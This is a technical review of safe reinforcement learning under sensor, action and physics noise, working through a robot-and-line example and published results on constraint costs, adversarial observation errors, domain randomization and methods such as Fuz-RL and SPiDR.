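If the robot also has a constant error b that shifts it towards the line, the cost becomes 1,000 × Q((m − b)/σ). With the same 3.92 cm margin and 2 cm of noise, a 2 cm bias leaves 1.92 cm of margin, or 0.96 standard deviations, and the cost rises from 25 to about 169. White noise alone would have to grow to 4.1 cm to raise the cost as much.

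A bias can also push the cost past 500. If b is 8 cm, the robot is over the line on about 979 of the 1,000 steps.

A designer might try to allow for the bias by combining it with the noise into one root-mean-square error, √(2² + 2²) = 2.8 cm, and training with white noise of that size. The policy would then keep a margin of 5.5 cm, and its cost on the real robot would be 38, well below 169 but still above the limit. Training with just over 3 cm of noise would be enough, since the margin would then be 5.92 cm, or the original 3.92 cm plus 2 cm for the bias. The designer needs some idea of how large the bias is to choose that figure.

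Vlastelica and colleagues distinguish randomness inherent in a system from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge, which more data can reduce. An unmeasured bias is the second kind. Their planner treats the two differently when it explores, but its safety check counts both, because either can push the robot across the boundary.

### Retraining at each noise level

A policy retrained at noise level σ can choose a new margin. Reward is higher near the line, so the best policy moves in until its cost equals the limit. For a limit of 25 this gives

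m = 1.96σ

The margin is 2.0 cm at σ = 1 cm, 3.9 cm at 2 cm, 7.8 cm at 4 cm and 15.7 cm at 8 cm, while the constraint cost is 25 at every noise level. If each centimetre of margin reduces reward by one point, the policy trained at σ = 8 cm earns nearly 14 points less than the one trained at σ = 1 cm.

Retraining with less noise has the opposite effect. When σ falls from 2 cm to 1 cm, the old policy's cost drops to 0.04. A retrained policy moves closer to the line and earns more reward, but its cost goes back up to 25, so the more accurate robot is no safer.

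The margin grows in proportion to σ, but σ doesn't have to grow in proportion to the sensor noise, because the policy can learn to react less sharply. In the earlier feedback loop, doubling only the sensor noise lowered the best k from 0.2 to 0.11. With the lower k, the margin has to grow by 38% instead of 100%.

Control engineers use the same margin formula in model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly plans a few steps ahead and carries out the first. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Initial State and Variance Interpolation* (2023) sets the margin between the planned state and the boundary to the error's standard deviation times the Gaussian quantile (1.96 here). *Chance Constraint Tuning for Optimal Power Flow* (2020) applies the idea to electricity generators and notes that such a margin gives exactly the permitted violation probability when the plan is right at its tightened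 limit and the error distribution is known perfectly.

If only the mean and standard deviation of the error are known, Cantelli's inequality gives a safe margin. *(Stochastic) Model Predictive Control* (2021) gives the multiplier on σ as √(β/(1 − β)), where β is the required probability of staying on the permitted side. *An MPC approach to output-feedback control of stochastic linear discrete-time systems* (2014) has an equivalent formula. With β = 0.975, the multiplier is 6.24, so at σ = 2 cm the robot would need a margin of 12.5 cm, more than three times the Gaussian margin.

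The larger margin covers some unusual error distributions. For example, suppose the error is slightly more than 3.92 cm towards the line on about a fifth of steps and about 1 cm away from it on the rest. The mean is zero and the standard deviation is 2 cm, yet a robot with the Gaussian margin would have a cost of about 206. Real errors are rarely distributed this way, but the assumed distribution matters more as the limit gets stricter. For a limit of 1 unsafe step in 1,000, the margin is 6.2 cm for Gaussian error and 63 cm for an unknown distribution.

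The reward lost in retraining also depends on which errors the policy has to withstand. Liu and colleagues used a task where a simulated car earns reward by circling but must stay inside a narrower region. They trained one policy with random errors in its observations and others with worst-case errors of the same maximum size. When tested without errors, a policy trained in the ordinary way earned a reward of 447, the one trained with random errors earned 430, and those trained with worst-case errors earned 270 and 275.

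The line example suggests why. If sensor errors are uniform between −ε and +ε and independent at each step, feedback at k = 0.2 averages them out, and a margin of about 0.4ε is enough. If the worst possible error can persist from step to step, the robot needs a margin of ε.

### When no policy can meet the limit

The robot can move away from one line as far as necessary, but not if there is another line behind it. Suppose it has to work in a corridor that leaves its centre 20 cm of room. The safest place is the middle, 10 cm from either side, where the expected cost is

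C = 1,000 × 2 × Q(10/σ)

Both sides now share the allowance of 25 unsafe steps, so each margin has to be 2.24σ instead of 1.96σ. The corridor must be at least 4.48σ wide, so 20 cm is enough only up to σ = 4.46 cm. The lowest possible cost is 45.5 at σ = 5 cm and 211 at σ = 8 cm.

In such a corridor, no policy meets the cost limit, so PPO-Lagrangian can't find one. The measured cost stays above the limit, so the multiplier λ keeps rising and the reward counts for less and less. A researcher who sees the cost rise with training noise should therefore check whether any policy could have met the limit at that noise level before attributing the rise to the algorithm.

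If the robot can stay out of the corridor, it can meet the limit again. Suppose that waiting outside incurs no cost and earns no reward. At σ = 5 cm, the robot can enter in 55% of episodes and wait outside in the rest, which gives an average cost of 0.55 × 45.5 ≈ 25. This meets the limit even though the expected cost is still 45.5 in each episode where the robot enters.

### Why the best policy sits at the limit

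Liu and colleagues use the same kind of mixing to prove the result stated earlier, that the best permitted policy has an expected cost exactly equal to the limit. Their proof assumes that some policy earns more reward than the best permitted one, which is possible only if it exceeds the limit.

Suppose that the best permitted policy had an expected cost C* below the limit d. Let C′ be the expected cost of a more rewarding policy that exceeds the limit. At the start of each episode, toss a biased coin and follow the unsafe policy for the whole episode with probability

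α = (d − C*)/(C′ − C*)

This mixture has an average cost of αC′ + (1 − α)C* = d, so it is permitted. Its average reward is higher than that of the supposed best policy, which is a contradiction.

For example, suppose a careful route has a constraint cost of 5 and a reward of 10, while a risky route has a cost of 50 and a reward of 12. If the average cost must not exceed 25, a policy that picks between them at random should take the risky route with probability 20/45, or about 44% of the time. Its average reward is then about 10.9, and its average cost is 25.

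The proof needs a policy that remembers the result of the coin toss, which an ordinary policy can't do. Liu and colleagues argue that memory is usually unnecessary, because in most environments some ordinary policy has a cost exactly at the limit. But that policy isn't necessarily the best one. For example, a compromise between the two routes might have a cost of 25 and a reward of only 3, in which case the best policy without a coin takes the careful route and has a cost of 5. The line example doesn't need the coin, because moving closer to the line steadily increases both reward and cost.

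The result doesn't apply when violating the constraint doesn't increase reward. If the best place to work is 10 cm from the line, the robot will stay there at σ = 2 cm with a cost close to zero, and it can tolerate much more noise before its cost reaches 25.

Trained policies also don't always reach the theoretical optimum. Liu and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian on six tasks with a cost limit of 5, and the average costs without perturbation ranged from 0 to 4.6. Noise could therefore raise the cost of several of these policies somewhat before it exceeded the limit, but only because training had left their costs below it.

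### The same average from very different episodes

Two robots each keep a margin of 3.92 cm. The noisy robot has an independent position error on each step, with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The biased robot's error is drawn from the same distribution once per episode and stays fixed for all 1,000 steps.

The noisy robot and the biased robot both have an expected cost of 25. For the noisy robot, the standard deviation of the cost is √(1,000 × 0.025 × 0.975) = 4.9, so about 95% of its episodes have a cost between 15 and 35. The biased robot spends the whole episode over the line in 2.5% of episodes and never crosses it in the rest, so its cost is either 1,000 or 0.

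Counting the episodes that exceed the limit makes the biased robot look better. The noisy robot exceeds the limit of 25 in about 45% of episodes, usually by a few steps, while the biased robot exceeds it in 2.5%. A short test can miss the problem, because the biased robot has a 60% chance of completing 20 episodes without a violation.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, instead measure the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes. By this measure, the noisy robot scores about 34. The biased robot scores 250, because a quarter of its worst episodes cost 1,000 and the rest cost nothing. They call a policy tail-safe only if this average is within the limit, and neither robot would pass.

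They tested trained policies on Safety-Gymnasium with the usual cost limit of 25. On a task where the robot pushes a box past hazards, one algorithm had a mean cost of 20, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 204. Those episodes account for almost all the cost, since a tenth of 204 is 20.4, which rounds to the mean of 20.

These tests had no added noise, and the policies always took their mean action, so the differences between episodes presumably came mainly from the hazard layout, which changed every time. Like the biased robot's error, a difficult layout lasts for the whole episode and can cause violations throughout it.

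Some researchers constrain individual steps rather than episode totals. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* applies a risk measure to the distribution of single-step outcomes. This can penalize rare, very costly steps, but it can't distinguish these two robots, because both are over the line on 2.5% of steps overall.

*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes checking each action before the robot takes it, against a threshold that depends on the remaining budget and time. This check could stop a robot that has already used up its budget. But if it relies on the same biased sensor as the policy, it won't detect that the robot has exceeded its budget.

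### A worst-case bound

The cost curve requires a known margin and a known error distribution. Liu and colleagues also prove a bound that requires neither. It covers every error in the observations of size at most ε, including a constant bias and errors chosen by an adversary. If a policy's expected cost without errors is within the limit d, its expected cost with them satisfies

C ≤ d + 2LεC_m · (1/(1 − γ) + 4γLε/(1 − γ)²) · (p_s + γ/(1 − γ))

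Here γ is the discount factor, C_m is the highest cost of a single step, and p_s is the highest probability that one action takes the robot into an unsafe state. L measures how sharply the policy reacts to a change in the observation, which changes the probability of any set of actions by at most L times the size of that change.

Take γ = 0.99, L = 1, ε = 0.05, C_m = 1 and p_s = 0.1. The additional cost is then at most

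0.1 × (100 + 1,980) × 99.1 ≈ 20,600

Even if every step is unsafe, the discounted cost is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the bound is correct but rules nothing out at these values. One term also appears to be twice as large as the proof requires. Correcting it would lower the bound to about 10,800, still more than a hundred times the largest possible cost.

The bound is so loose because it assumes the worst case at several stages. The factor of 99.1 allows for one wrong action making every later step unsafe. The 100 adds up this risk over the whole episode, and the 1,980 allows for the robot visiting different states because its actions have changed. With these values, the bound falls below 100 only if ε is less than about 0.0025 and the limit is close to zero.

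The safety margin barely affects the bound. A robot that stays far from hazards has a smaller p_s, but reducing p_s from 0.1 to 0 lowers the bound by only 0.1%. In the line example, however, the cost can be negligible or in the hundreds, depending on the margin. Because the bound barely depends on the margin, it rises as soon as ε is above zero instead of staying flat at first.

Using L = 1 is also generous, because L is about 27 per metre for the controller described earlier, which has a gain of 20 per metre and an exploration spread of 0.3. Switching exploration off makes L infinite unless the policy ignores its observations, because even a tiny change in the observation then moves all the probability from one action to another. The bound therefore doesn't cover policies tested without exploration, as Tetteh and Fleming's were.

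Gaussian noise also violates the assumption that errors have a maximum size. Setting ε to three standard deviations covers 99.7% of readings from one sensor, but all 1,000 readings in an episode have only a 7% chance of staying within it. To cover a whole episode with 99% probability, ε has to be 4.4 standard deviations. A designer could cut off the simulated noise at some maximum, but the real sensor's errors would still have to stay below it.

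The formula is more useful for identifying what matters than for predicting cost. A smaller L lowers the bound, and training with observation noise tends to reduce L but doesn't guarantee any particular value.

### When cost falls as noise grows

The cost curve assumes that the robot keeps working near the line however noisy it becomes. On many tasks it first has to get there, and noise can prevent that. If f is the fraction of the episode that the robot spends working near the line, and it incurs no cost elsewhere, the cost becomes

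C = 1,000 × f × Q(m/σ)

Suppose that f, the fraction of steps the robot spends near the line, is 1 at σ = 2 cm, 0.5 at 4 cm and 0.05 at 8 cm, because the robot gets lost more often as noise grows. With a margin of 3.92 cm, the cost is 25, 82 and 16 respectively. The cost is lowest at the highest noise level, even though the robot crosses the line on 31% of the steps it spends nearby. A graph of total cost alone would suggest that the robot had become safer.

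Liu and colleagues found this effect when they deliberately added errors to the observations. One of their attacks, which changes the policy's actions as much as possible, lowered the reward but often failed to raise the cost. They attribute this to the robot staying away from risky regions. On the circling task with the simulated car, this attack raised the cost less than random errors did.

Another attack is designed to minimize the reward. For a simulated four-legged robot on the same kind of task, it reduced the average reward by 90, to 68, and the average cost by 1.5, to 1.2. The disturbance made the robot worse at circling, so it had less reason to be near the edge of the permitted region.

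Reporting the reward next to the cost makes this easier to spot. If both fall as noise grows, the robot may be doing less of its task. The cost per step spent near a hazard is a more direct measure because it removes the factor f.

A robot that no longer does its task isn't necessarily safe. Tetteh and Fleming tried four ways of making the constraint stricter, without added noise, on a task where a simple robot drives to goals past hazards. As the penalties increased, the reward approached zero, but the robots still sometimes spent long periods inside hazards, and the worst tenth of episodes still had an average cost above about 130.

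## What constraint costs have experiments measured under noise?

Measured costs only partly match the predicted curve. In the most complete set of experiments, small random errors in the observations took some policies from almost no violations to several times the cost limit, but barely affected others. Retraining with the same noise usually brought the cost back under the limit. It protected much less against adversarial errors, and on one task it made them more harmful.

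### Random observation errors on six tasks

Liu and colleagues ran these experiments with a simulated car, drone and four-legged "ant", each of which learned two tasks. In Run, the robot earns reward for moving fast between two boundaries. Each step outside the boundaries adds 1 to the cost, and so does each step above a speed limit. Circle is the circling task from the previous section, and each step outside its permitted region adds 1 to the cost. The cost limit is 5 per episode.

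The policies were trained with a version of PPO-Lagrangian in which a PID controller sets the multiplier λ. The controller adjusts λ according to the excess cost, its accumulated total and its rate of change, which reduces the swings in cost during training.

The noise was uniform, not Gaussian. At every step, each observation channel received a random error between −ε and +ε, with ε = 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone and the ant. For ε = 0.05, the standard deviation is 0.029, and Gaussian noise with that standard deviation would fall outside ±0.05 in about 8% of readings.

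The table gives the average constraint cost over five training runs, with 50 test episodes each:

| Task | Steps per episode | Trained and tested without noise | Trained without noise, tested with it | Trained and tested with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 200 | 0.2 | 16.7 | 1.0 |
| Drone-Run | 100 | 0.0 | 20.5 | 1.2 |
| Ant-Run | 200 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Car-Circle | 300 | 1.3 | 29.6 | 2.1 |
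| Drone-Circle | 300 | 4.6 | 14.3 | 7.3 |
| Ant-Circle | 300 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

In the earlier notation, the three cost columns are cost(0, 0), cost(0, σ) and cost(σ, σ).

The car and drone results fall on the steep part of the curve. On Car-Run, the noise raised the constraint cost a hundredfold, from 0.08% of steps to 8.3%, assuming each step counts at most once. In the line example, a position error only 2.3 times as large would have the same effect, so the noise may not have disturbed the car's movement very much.

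The ant's cost hardly changed, as if it were still on the flat part of the curve. One possible reason is that a walking robot's speed and position already vary a lot from step to step, so a small independent sensor error adds little. The ant may also react less sharply to its readings. The costs alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

Two noise levels per task are too few to trace a curve. Liu and colleagues also plotted cost against ε, and report that cost generally rose with the size of the errors. They found a significant increase even for small errors when the errors were chosen to do harm. This differs from the long flat start predicted for random errors because, if every error pushes the same way, the cost can jump as soon as the total shift exceeds the margin.

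After retraining with noise, the results were close to the prediction. The cost was below 5 on five of the six tasks and exceeded the limit only on Drone-Circle, at 7.3. On the other five, the retrained policies stayed below the limit rather than at it, but so did the policies trained without noise.

Retraining should also reduce the reward. Measured without noise, the reward fell by at most 4% on four tasks and by 25% on Ant-Circle, and it rose by 3% on Drone-Circle. Noise had hardly raised the constraint cost on Ant-Circle before retraining, so retraining had almost no benefit there.

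### Errors chosen to do harm

Liu and colleagues then replaced the random errors with deliberately harmful ones of the same maximum size. In their cost-maximising attack, a neural network learns during training to predict the future cost of each action. At every test step, the attack searches within ε of the true observation for a reading that would make the policy choose an action with a high predicted cost. The policy then acts on that false reading.

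A reward-maximising attack does the same with predicted reward. The most rewarding behaviour in these tasks is unsafe, so this attack also pushes the policy over the limit. The third attack is the one from the previous section that changes actions.

The table compares policies trained without noise ("plain") and with random noise ("noisy"):

| Task | Cost-maximising, plain | Cost-maximising, noisy | Reward-maximising, plain | Reward-maximising, noisy | Action-changing, plain | Action-changing, noisy |
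|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 184.0 | 183.8 | 184.1 | 183.9 | 0.04 | 3.5 |
| Drone-Run | 79.0 | 0.04 | 78.8 | 33.3 | 48.3 | 5.6 |
| Ant-Run | 65.6 | 54.5 | 120.7 | 81.0 | 7.1 | 5.3 |
| Car-Circle | 38.6 | 70.9 | 89.2 | 95.2 | 4.9 | 103.5 |
| Drone-Circle | 24.1 | 12.9 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 42.0 | 32.8 |
| Ant-Circle | 67.4 | 35.7 | 80.6 | 54.5 | 4.9 | 4.3 |

On Car-Run, the cost under the cost-maximising attack was 184 with or without noise training, but noise training cut the speed-up caused by the attack by more than half. Reward on this task comes mainly from distance covered, so it is a rough measure of speed. The attack raised the plain policy's reward from 561 to 625, but the noise-trained policy's only from 557 to 584. We would expect this smaller increase if noise training makes a policy react less sharply to its readings.

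The noise-trained car still exceeded the speed limit on almost every step because it had already been driving so close to the limit. A policy trained with another method reached a reward of 567 under the attack with a cost of 14, so the limit seems to correspond to a reward of about 565. Once the car is steadily above the limit, going faster doesn't add to the cost, so the cost doesn't reflect that one policy was much less affected than the other.

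In Drone-Run, the cost-maximising attack produced a cost of 79.0 with the plain policy and 0.04 with the noise-trained one, but the reward-maximising attack raised the noise-trained policy's cost to 33.3. A true worst-case attack would have raised it at least that far, because it finds the errors of a given size that produce the highest cost. The cost-maximising attack relies on the network's predictions of future cost, which were evidently poor for this policy. All the "worst-case" costs in the table are therefore lower bounds, and a low one may only mean that the attack failed.

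Car-Circle gives the most troubling result for noise as a safety measure. Noise training cut the cost under random errors from 29.6 to 2.1, but raised it under all three attacks in the table. Under the action-changing attack, noise training raised the cost from 4.9 to 103.5, or about a third of all steps. The rewards again suggest why. This attack reduced the plain policy's reward from 447 to 181, so the car was circling little and had less chance to leave the permitted region. The noise-trained policy kept a reward of 337 under the same attack. It probably circled better with bad readings and so spent more time where it could cross the boundary.

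Liu and colleagues also averaged the cost over five kinds of error: random errors, the three attacks in the table, and a version of the action-changing attack that acts only when the predicted cost is high. Noise training lowered this average on five tasks and raised it on Car-Circle, from 31 to 52. Even after noise training, the average was above 11 on every task, and the limit was 5.

### When lower reward doesn't mean lower cost

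The action-changing attack lowered reward without raising cost most clearly in Car-Run. The plain policy's reward fell from 561 to 501 and its cost from 0.16 to 0.04, presumably because the car drove more slowly.

The reward-minimising attack also lowered the plain policies' rewards on all three Run tasks, by between 65 and 180 points, but their costs were 0.0 for the car, 0.0 for the drone and 0.03 for the ant. Testing these policies only with errors that reduce their reward would therefore make them look very safe.

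On Drone-Circle, by contrast, the action-changing attack cut the plain policy's reward from 707 to 265 but raised its cost from 4.6 to 42.0, about three times the cost under random errors. A drone with bad readings may drift out of the permitted region instead of slowing down. The effect of disrupting a policy therefore depends on what the robot does when it fails, which can't be inferred from a drop in reward.

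### Training against harmful errors

Liu and colleagues also trained PPO-Lagrangian against their own attacks, gradually increasing the size of the errors so that the policy could first learn the task. Policies trained against the cost-maximising attack had constraint costs between 0 and 3 under that attack on all six tasks.

In Car-Run, the policy managed this by learning to stay below the speed limit by a margin about as large as the effect of the errors. Without errors, its reward was 506, about 10% less than the plain policy's. Under attack, its reward rose to 553, so the car sped up by nearly a tenth but apparently stayed just below the limit.

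The loss of reward was larger on other tasks. When measured without errors, rewards were 10% to 56% lower than those of the plain policies, with the largest loss on Drone-Circle.

The policies trained against the cost-maximising attack had costs of up to 13.5 under the reward-maximising attack, well above the limit of 5. In theory, a policy that stays within its limit under the worst possible error is also safe under every other error of that size. But the training attack only approximates the worst error, so this guarantee doesn't apply to the trained policies.

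The learning algorithm can matter as much as the noise. Liu and colleagues repeated the test on Car-Run with two other safe learning algorithms, FOCOPS and CVPO. Without errors, all three algorithms had average costs of 0.2 or less. Under the cost-maximising attack, the cost was 27 for FOCOPS, 23 for CVPO and 184 for PPO-Lagrangian. FOCOPS and CVPO also had lower rewards without errors (509 and 530, against 561 for PPO-Lagrangian), so they probably drove further below the speed limit. A near-zero cost in a clean simulator does not measure how large that margin is.

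### Do random actions in training help?

Many algorithms encourage exploration by rewarding randomness in the policy's actions. SAC, one of the algorithms in the cart-pole tests, adds a bonus proportional to the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its action choices are. Random actions during training act much like action noise, so a larger bonus might make the policy more tolerant of noise.

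Liu and colleagues tested this with the Lagrangian version of SAC, using four weights for the bonus and the same ε of 0.05. The costs were:

| Entropy weight | Car-Run, no errors | Car-Run, cost-maximising | Car-Circle, no errors | Car-Circle, cost-maximising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0 | 42 | 5.2 | 84 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 90 | 1.2 | 66 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 73 | 0.9 | 93 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 168 | 1.0 | 113 |

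On both tasks, the largest bonus weight gave the highest constraint cost under attack, so more randomness did not make the policies safer. The differences between the smaller weights could easily be chance, because the standard deviations on Car-Run were between 29 and 54. The smallest weight also gave a much lower reward on Car-Run than the largest (435 against 545), so its lower cost may reflect slower driving.

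This experiment put the test errors in the observations, so it doesn't rule out that random actions in training help against random errors in the actions, which are closer to the training conditions.

### Which kind of error does the most harm?

The experiments described so far had errors only in the observations. *Fuz-RL* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared errors in the observations, the actions and the physics, using safe-control-gym's cart-pole and a drone that moves in a vertical plane. Each system had to either hold a position (stabilisation) or follow a path (tracking). The constraints were to keep the pole within 0.2 rad of upright and the drone's height between 0.5 and 1.5 m.

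The observation errors were Gaussian white noise, and the physics errors were Gaussian errors in the pole's length and mass or the drone's mass and inertia. The action error, labelled impulse noise, was a constant force that started at step 20, lasted 80 steps and then faded by 10% per step. Those 80 steps are about half of a 150-step cart-pole episode and a third of a 250-step drone episode, so the force was much closer to a bias than to the two-step impulses that Glossop and colleagues used.

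For PPO-Lagrangian, the average shares of constraint violations over ten training runs were:

| Task | Observation errors | Action errors | Errors in the physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, stabilisation | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Cart-pole, tracking | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Drone, stabilisation | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Drone, tracking | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

Observation errors did the most harm to the cart-pole, but the drone was more vulnerable to action errors. When stabilising, the drone violated its constraints 13% of the time under observation noise and 52% of the time under action errors, so a test with observation noise alone would have missed the larger effect.

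The constraints partly explain these results. A standard deviation of 0.1, the largest noise level in the paper's appendix, is half the pole's permitted tilt. For the drone's height, 0.1 m is only a fifth of the distance from the middle of the permitted band to its edge, and a controller can average out much of the noise. Like the constant motor error in the feedback loop, a steady error in thrust can't be averaged out.

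The ranking also depends on the size of each error. Sensor error and force have no natural common scale, so doubling the observation noise could change which column is worst. The finding that the order changes between robots is more reliable, though even there the same force affects a cart and a drone differently.

The observation noise level is also unclear, because the main text of *Fuz-RL* gives a scale of up to 1 and the appendix gives a standard deviation of up to 0.1. A standard deviation of 1 rad would be five times the pole's permitted tilt, making the angle reading almost useless.

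The comparison of channels also lacks results for tests without errors. The cost limits were 1 for the cart-pole and 10 for the drone, or 0.7% and 4% of steps if each violation costs 1. Every figure in the table is far above these limits, but some of the excess may have been present without the errors. On drone tracking, another algorithm, CUP, had a share of steps in violation of 0.04, compared with 0.48 for PPO-Lagrangian under the same observation errors. This large gap suggests that noise alone doesn't explain PPO-Lagrangian's result.

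An error other than white noise also did the most harm on a simulated power grid with ten generators, where the controller has to keep the frequency within 0.2 Hz of 60 Hz. Gaussian measurement noise of 0.1 Hz gave PPO-Lagrangian a violation share of 0.17. A 100 ms delay combined with a 5% bias in the commands gave 0.16, and a drift of up to 10% in the generators' inertia and damping gave 0.52. Testing with white noise therefore gave a reasonable estimate of the harm from this delay and bias, but underestimated the harm from the drift.

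### Several errors at once

Wan and colleagues argue that errors from several sources can do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. In the line example, this happens when the robot has a margin of 3.92 cm and two independent position errors, each with a standard deviation of 1 cm. Either error alone gives a cost of 0.04. Together they have a standard deviation of 1.41 cm and give a cost of 2.8, about 35 times the sum of their separate costs.

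With two errors of 4 cm each, the reverse happens. Either one alone gives a cost of 164, but both together give 244, less than the sum of 328. The effect of combined errors is therefore easiest to underestimate when each one looks harmless by itself, and a test that adds noise to one channel at a time can miss it completely.

Their method, Fuz-RL, changes how a safe learning algorithm predicts future reward and cost. Around each state, it samples Gaussian errors at several sizes and averages the predictions for each size. It then combines these averages using learned weights gₖ, which are meant to allow for interactions between the sizes and to favour pessimistic predictions. The strength of the interaction, κ, comes from the equation

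(1 + κg₁)(1 + κg₂)…(1 + κg_K) = 1 + κ

where K is the number of sizes. With κ = 0, there is no interaction and the result is a plain weighted average.

In the main text, a softmax produces the weights, so they add up to 1. The left side then equals 1 + κ plus terms in κ² and higher powers, and for κ > −1 the two sides are equal only at κ = 0. The method described in the main text only averages predictions over Gaussian noise of various sizes. An appendix refers to a sigmoid instead, which wouldn't force the weights to add up to 1, so the software may work differently.

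The averaging still seems to help. Across three algorithms, four tasks and three kinds of error, Fuz-RL reduced the share of violations in 29 of 36 comparisons, left it unchanged in five and increased it in two. With PPO-Lagrangian on the stabilising drone, the share of violations under action errors fell from 0.52 to 0.43, still more than ten times the limit on the same assumption as before. Fuz-RL had fewer violations than RAMU, another robust method, in only about half of the comparisons.

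Wan and colleagues also tested PPO-Lagrangian on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks with observation noise from 0 to 0.5. But they had trained these policies with disturbances set to 0.5, so the test noise never exceeded the training level. The line example implies that if a policy stays within its limit at the training level, it will also do so at every lower level. The steep rise would begin only above 0.5, and the sweep did not test those levels.

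### Falls when training with action noise

*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) retrained a policy at four levels of Gaussian action noise on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane. During training, a separate recovery controller took over whenever the robot's height or tilt strayed too far from a normal upright posture, and returned control to the policy once the robot had recovered. *SafeExplorer* added the noise to the actions of both the policy and the recovery controller.

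They counted falls over the whole of training, which lasted 8 million steps. The results for ten training runs per level, as mean ± standard deviation, were:

| Standard deviation of action noise | Reward | Falls during training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,609 ± 1,062 | 164 ± 211 |
| 0.05 | 4,212 ± 587 | 182 ± 267 |
| 0.10 | 2,813 ± 981 | 388 ± 329 |
| 0.20 | 1,863 ± 542 | 1,659 ± 1,807 |

The average number of falls rises with noise in the predicted pattern. Noise of 0.05 adds only 11% to the number of falls, doubling the noise to 0.10 roughly doubles the falls, and doubling it again to 0.20 multiplies them by more than four.

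The spread between runs makes the shape much less certain. The increase from 0 to 0.10 is about 1.8 times its standard error, so it could still be chance. The evidence for an increase from 0 to 0.20 is stronger, at about 2.6 times its standard error. The flat start is also uncertain, because this much variation could easily hide a real increase of 50% at noise of 0.05.

This sweep also doesn't show how a fixed policy's cost changes with noise, because the policies were trained with the noise. Unlike PPO-Lagrangian, *SafeExplorer* doesn't set a cost limit, so nothing in its training keeps the number of falls constant as the noise grows.

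Daneshmand and colleagues describe noise of 0.20 as similar in size to the recovery controller's own actions. The steep rise may therefore come partly from the recovery controller failing to catch the robot, rather than from the policy putting it in danger more often. Even so, ordinary PPO without noise or a recovery controller had 5,505 falls in a comparable set of runs, more than three times as many as *SafeExplorer* at the highest noise level.

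Falls can also decline when a robot stops moving. In another experiment in the same paper, some HalfCheetah policies failed to learn and barely moved, and Daneshmand and colleagues warn that a low number of falls in such cases indicates inactivity, not safety. Inactivity didn't hide the effect of noise here. At a noise level of 0.20, the number of falls was ten times higher than without noise, even though the reward was 60% lower.

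Another setting affected falls more than the noise did. The sweep let the robot stray further before the recovery controller took over than the paper's main experiments did. With the stricter setting and no noise, the average number of falls was 15 in one set of ten runs and 33 in another with the same configuration. Compared with these averages, the looser setting increased falls by a factor of five to ten, while noise of 0.10 increased them by a factor of 2.4.

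The number of falls during training is also a poor measure of how often the finished policy falls. In the set of runs that averaged 33 training falls, the policies hardly fell near the end of training, even with the recovery controller switched off. Most of the falls had happened while the robot was still learning to run. Measuring how noise affects the finished policy would require freezing it and counting its falls at each noise level.

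## Do stronger methods keep the constraint better on the real system?

At least one stronger method does. SPiDR kept two real robots within their cost limits, while ordinary domain randomization exceeded the limits on both. A newer method gives a statistical guarantee for every policy it lets replace an older one, but its developers have tested it only in simulation. Neither group compared its method with plain noise injection, so these results don't show how much better either method is than noise.

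### Meeting the limit on average

Under a cost limit, domain randomization solves the problem

maximise E_ξ[R_ξ(π)]  subject to  E_ξ[C_ξ(π)] ≤ d

where ξ stands for the physical parameters drawn for an episode, and R_ξ and C_ξ are the expected reward and constraint cost in the simulator with those parameters. The limit applies to the average over simulators, but the real robot is one particular system. The best policy usually has an average cost right at the limit, so unless its cost is the same in every simulator, it exceeds the limit in some of them.

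In the line example, suppose the robot has 2 cm of position noise and a constant error. The error shifts it 2 cm towards the line in a third of the simulators, 2 cm away in another third, and not at all in the rest. The best policy then keeps a margin of just under 5 cm. Its cost is about 68 in the first group, 0.2 in the second and 6 in the third, which averages 25. A real robot shifted 2 cm towards the line would exceed the limit almost threefold, but its cost would still be far below the 169 of a policy that allowed only for the noise.

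Domain randomization can also fail when every simulator is nearly right. As et al. prove this with a robot that makes a single decision and then stays permanently in one of two states. One state gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 per step, and the other gives neither. In simulation, the bold action leads to the costly state with probability ½ + ε and the cautious action with probability ½. On the real system, both probabilities are higher by ε. If the cost limit equals the simulated cost of the bold action, training picks it because it earns more reward, but its real cost exceeds the limit.

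With a discount factor of 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 50.5 and the real cost is 51.5. The excess is always 99ε, so a small error causes a small violation here. The example proves that domain randomization has no guarantee, but not that the violations are large.

Randomizing over a wider range doesn't necessarily help. As and colleagues trained a simulated race car with a throttle parameter between 0.4 and 0.6, then widened the range in steps until it ran from 0.1 to 0.9. The policy still broke the constraint in a more realistic simulator. That simulator included tyre forces, which the training simulator lacked, and varying the throttle parameter can't reproduce the effect of a sliding tyre.

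### RAMU and the worst models

RAMU, by Queeney and Benosman, replaces the plain average over models with a coherent risk measure, which gives more weight to bad outcomes. One such measure is the average over the worst third of models. In the line example with three groups, this measure would require a cost of 25 in the group that sits too close to the line, so the margin would grow from just under 5 cm to 5.92 cm.

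RAMU applies the risk measure inside temporal-difference learning, which estimates a state's future cost from the next step's cost and the estimate for the next state. According to As and colleagues, it performs well on simulated benchmarks but has no formal safety guarantee. It collects its training data from one standard simulator, and its caution comes only from the estimates.

### SPiDR and disagreement between simulators

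SPiDR keeps domain randomization but changes the cost. It works as follows:

1. Draw many simulators with random physical parameters. Give each one a small ensemble of n further simulators, with parameters of their own.
2. At every step, carry out the policy's action in the main simulator. Also try the same action from the same state in each member of the ensemble.
3. Compute how much the n predicted next states differ, and add a multiple of this to the step's cost.
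4. Continue the episode from the main simulator's next state, and train the policy on the raised costs with any ordinary safe learning algorithm.

The cost used in training is

c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + λ·v(s, a),  v(s, a) = Σⱼ Var(s₁ⱼ, …, sₙⱼ)

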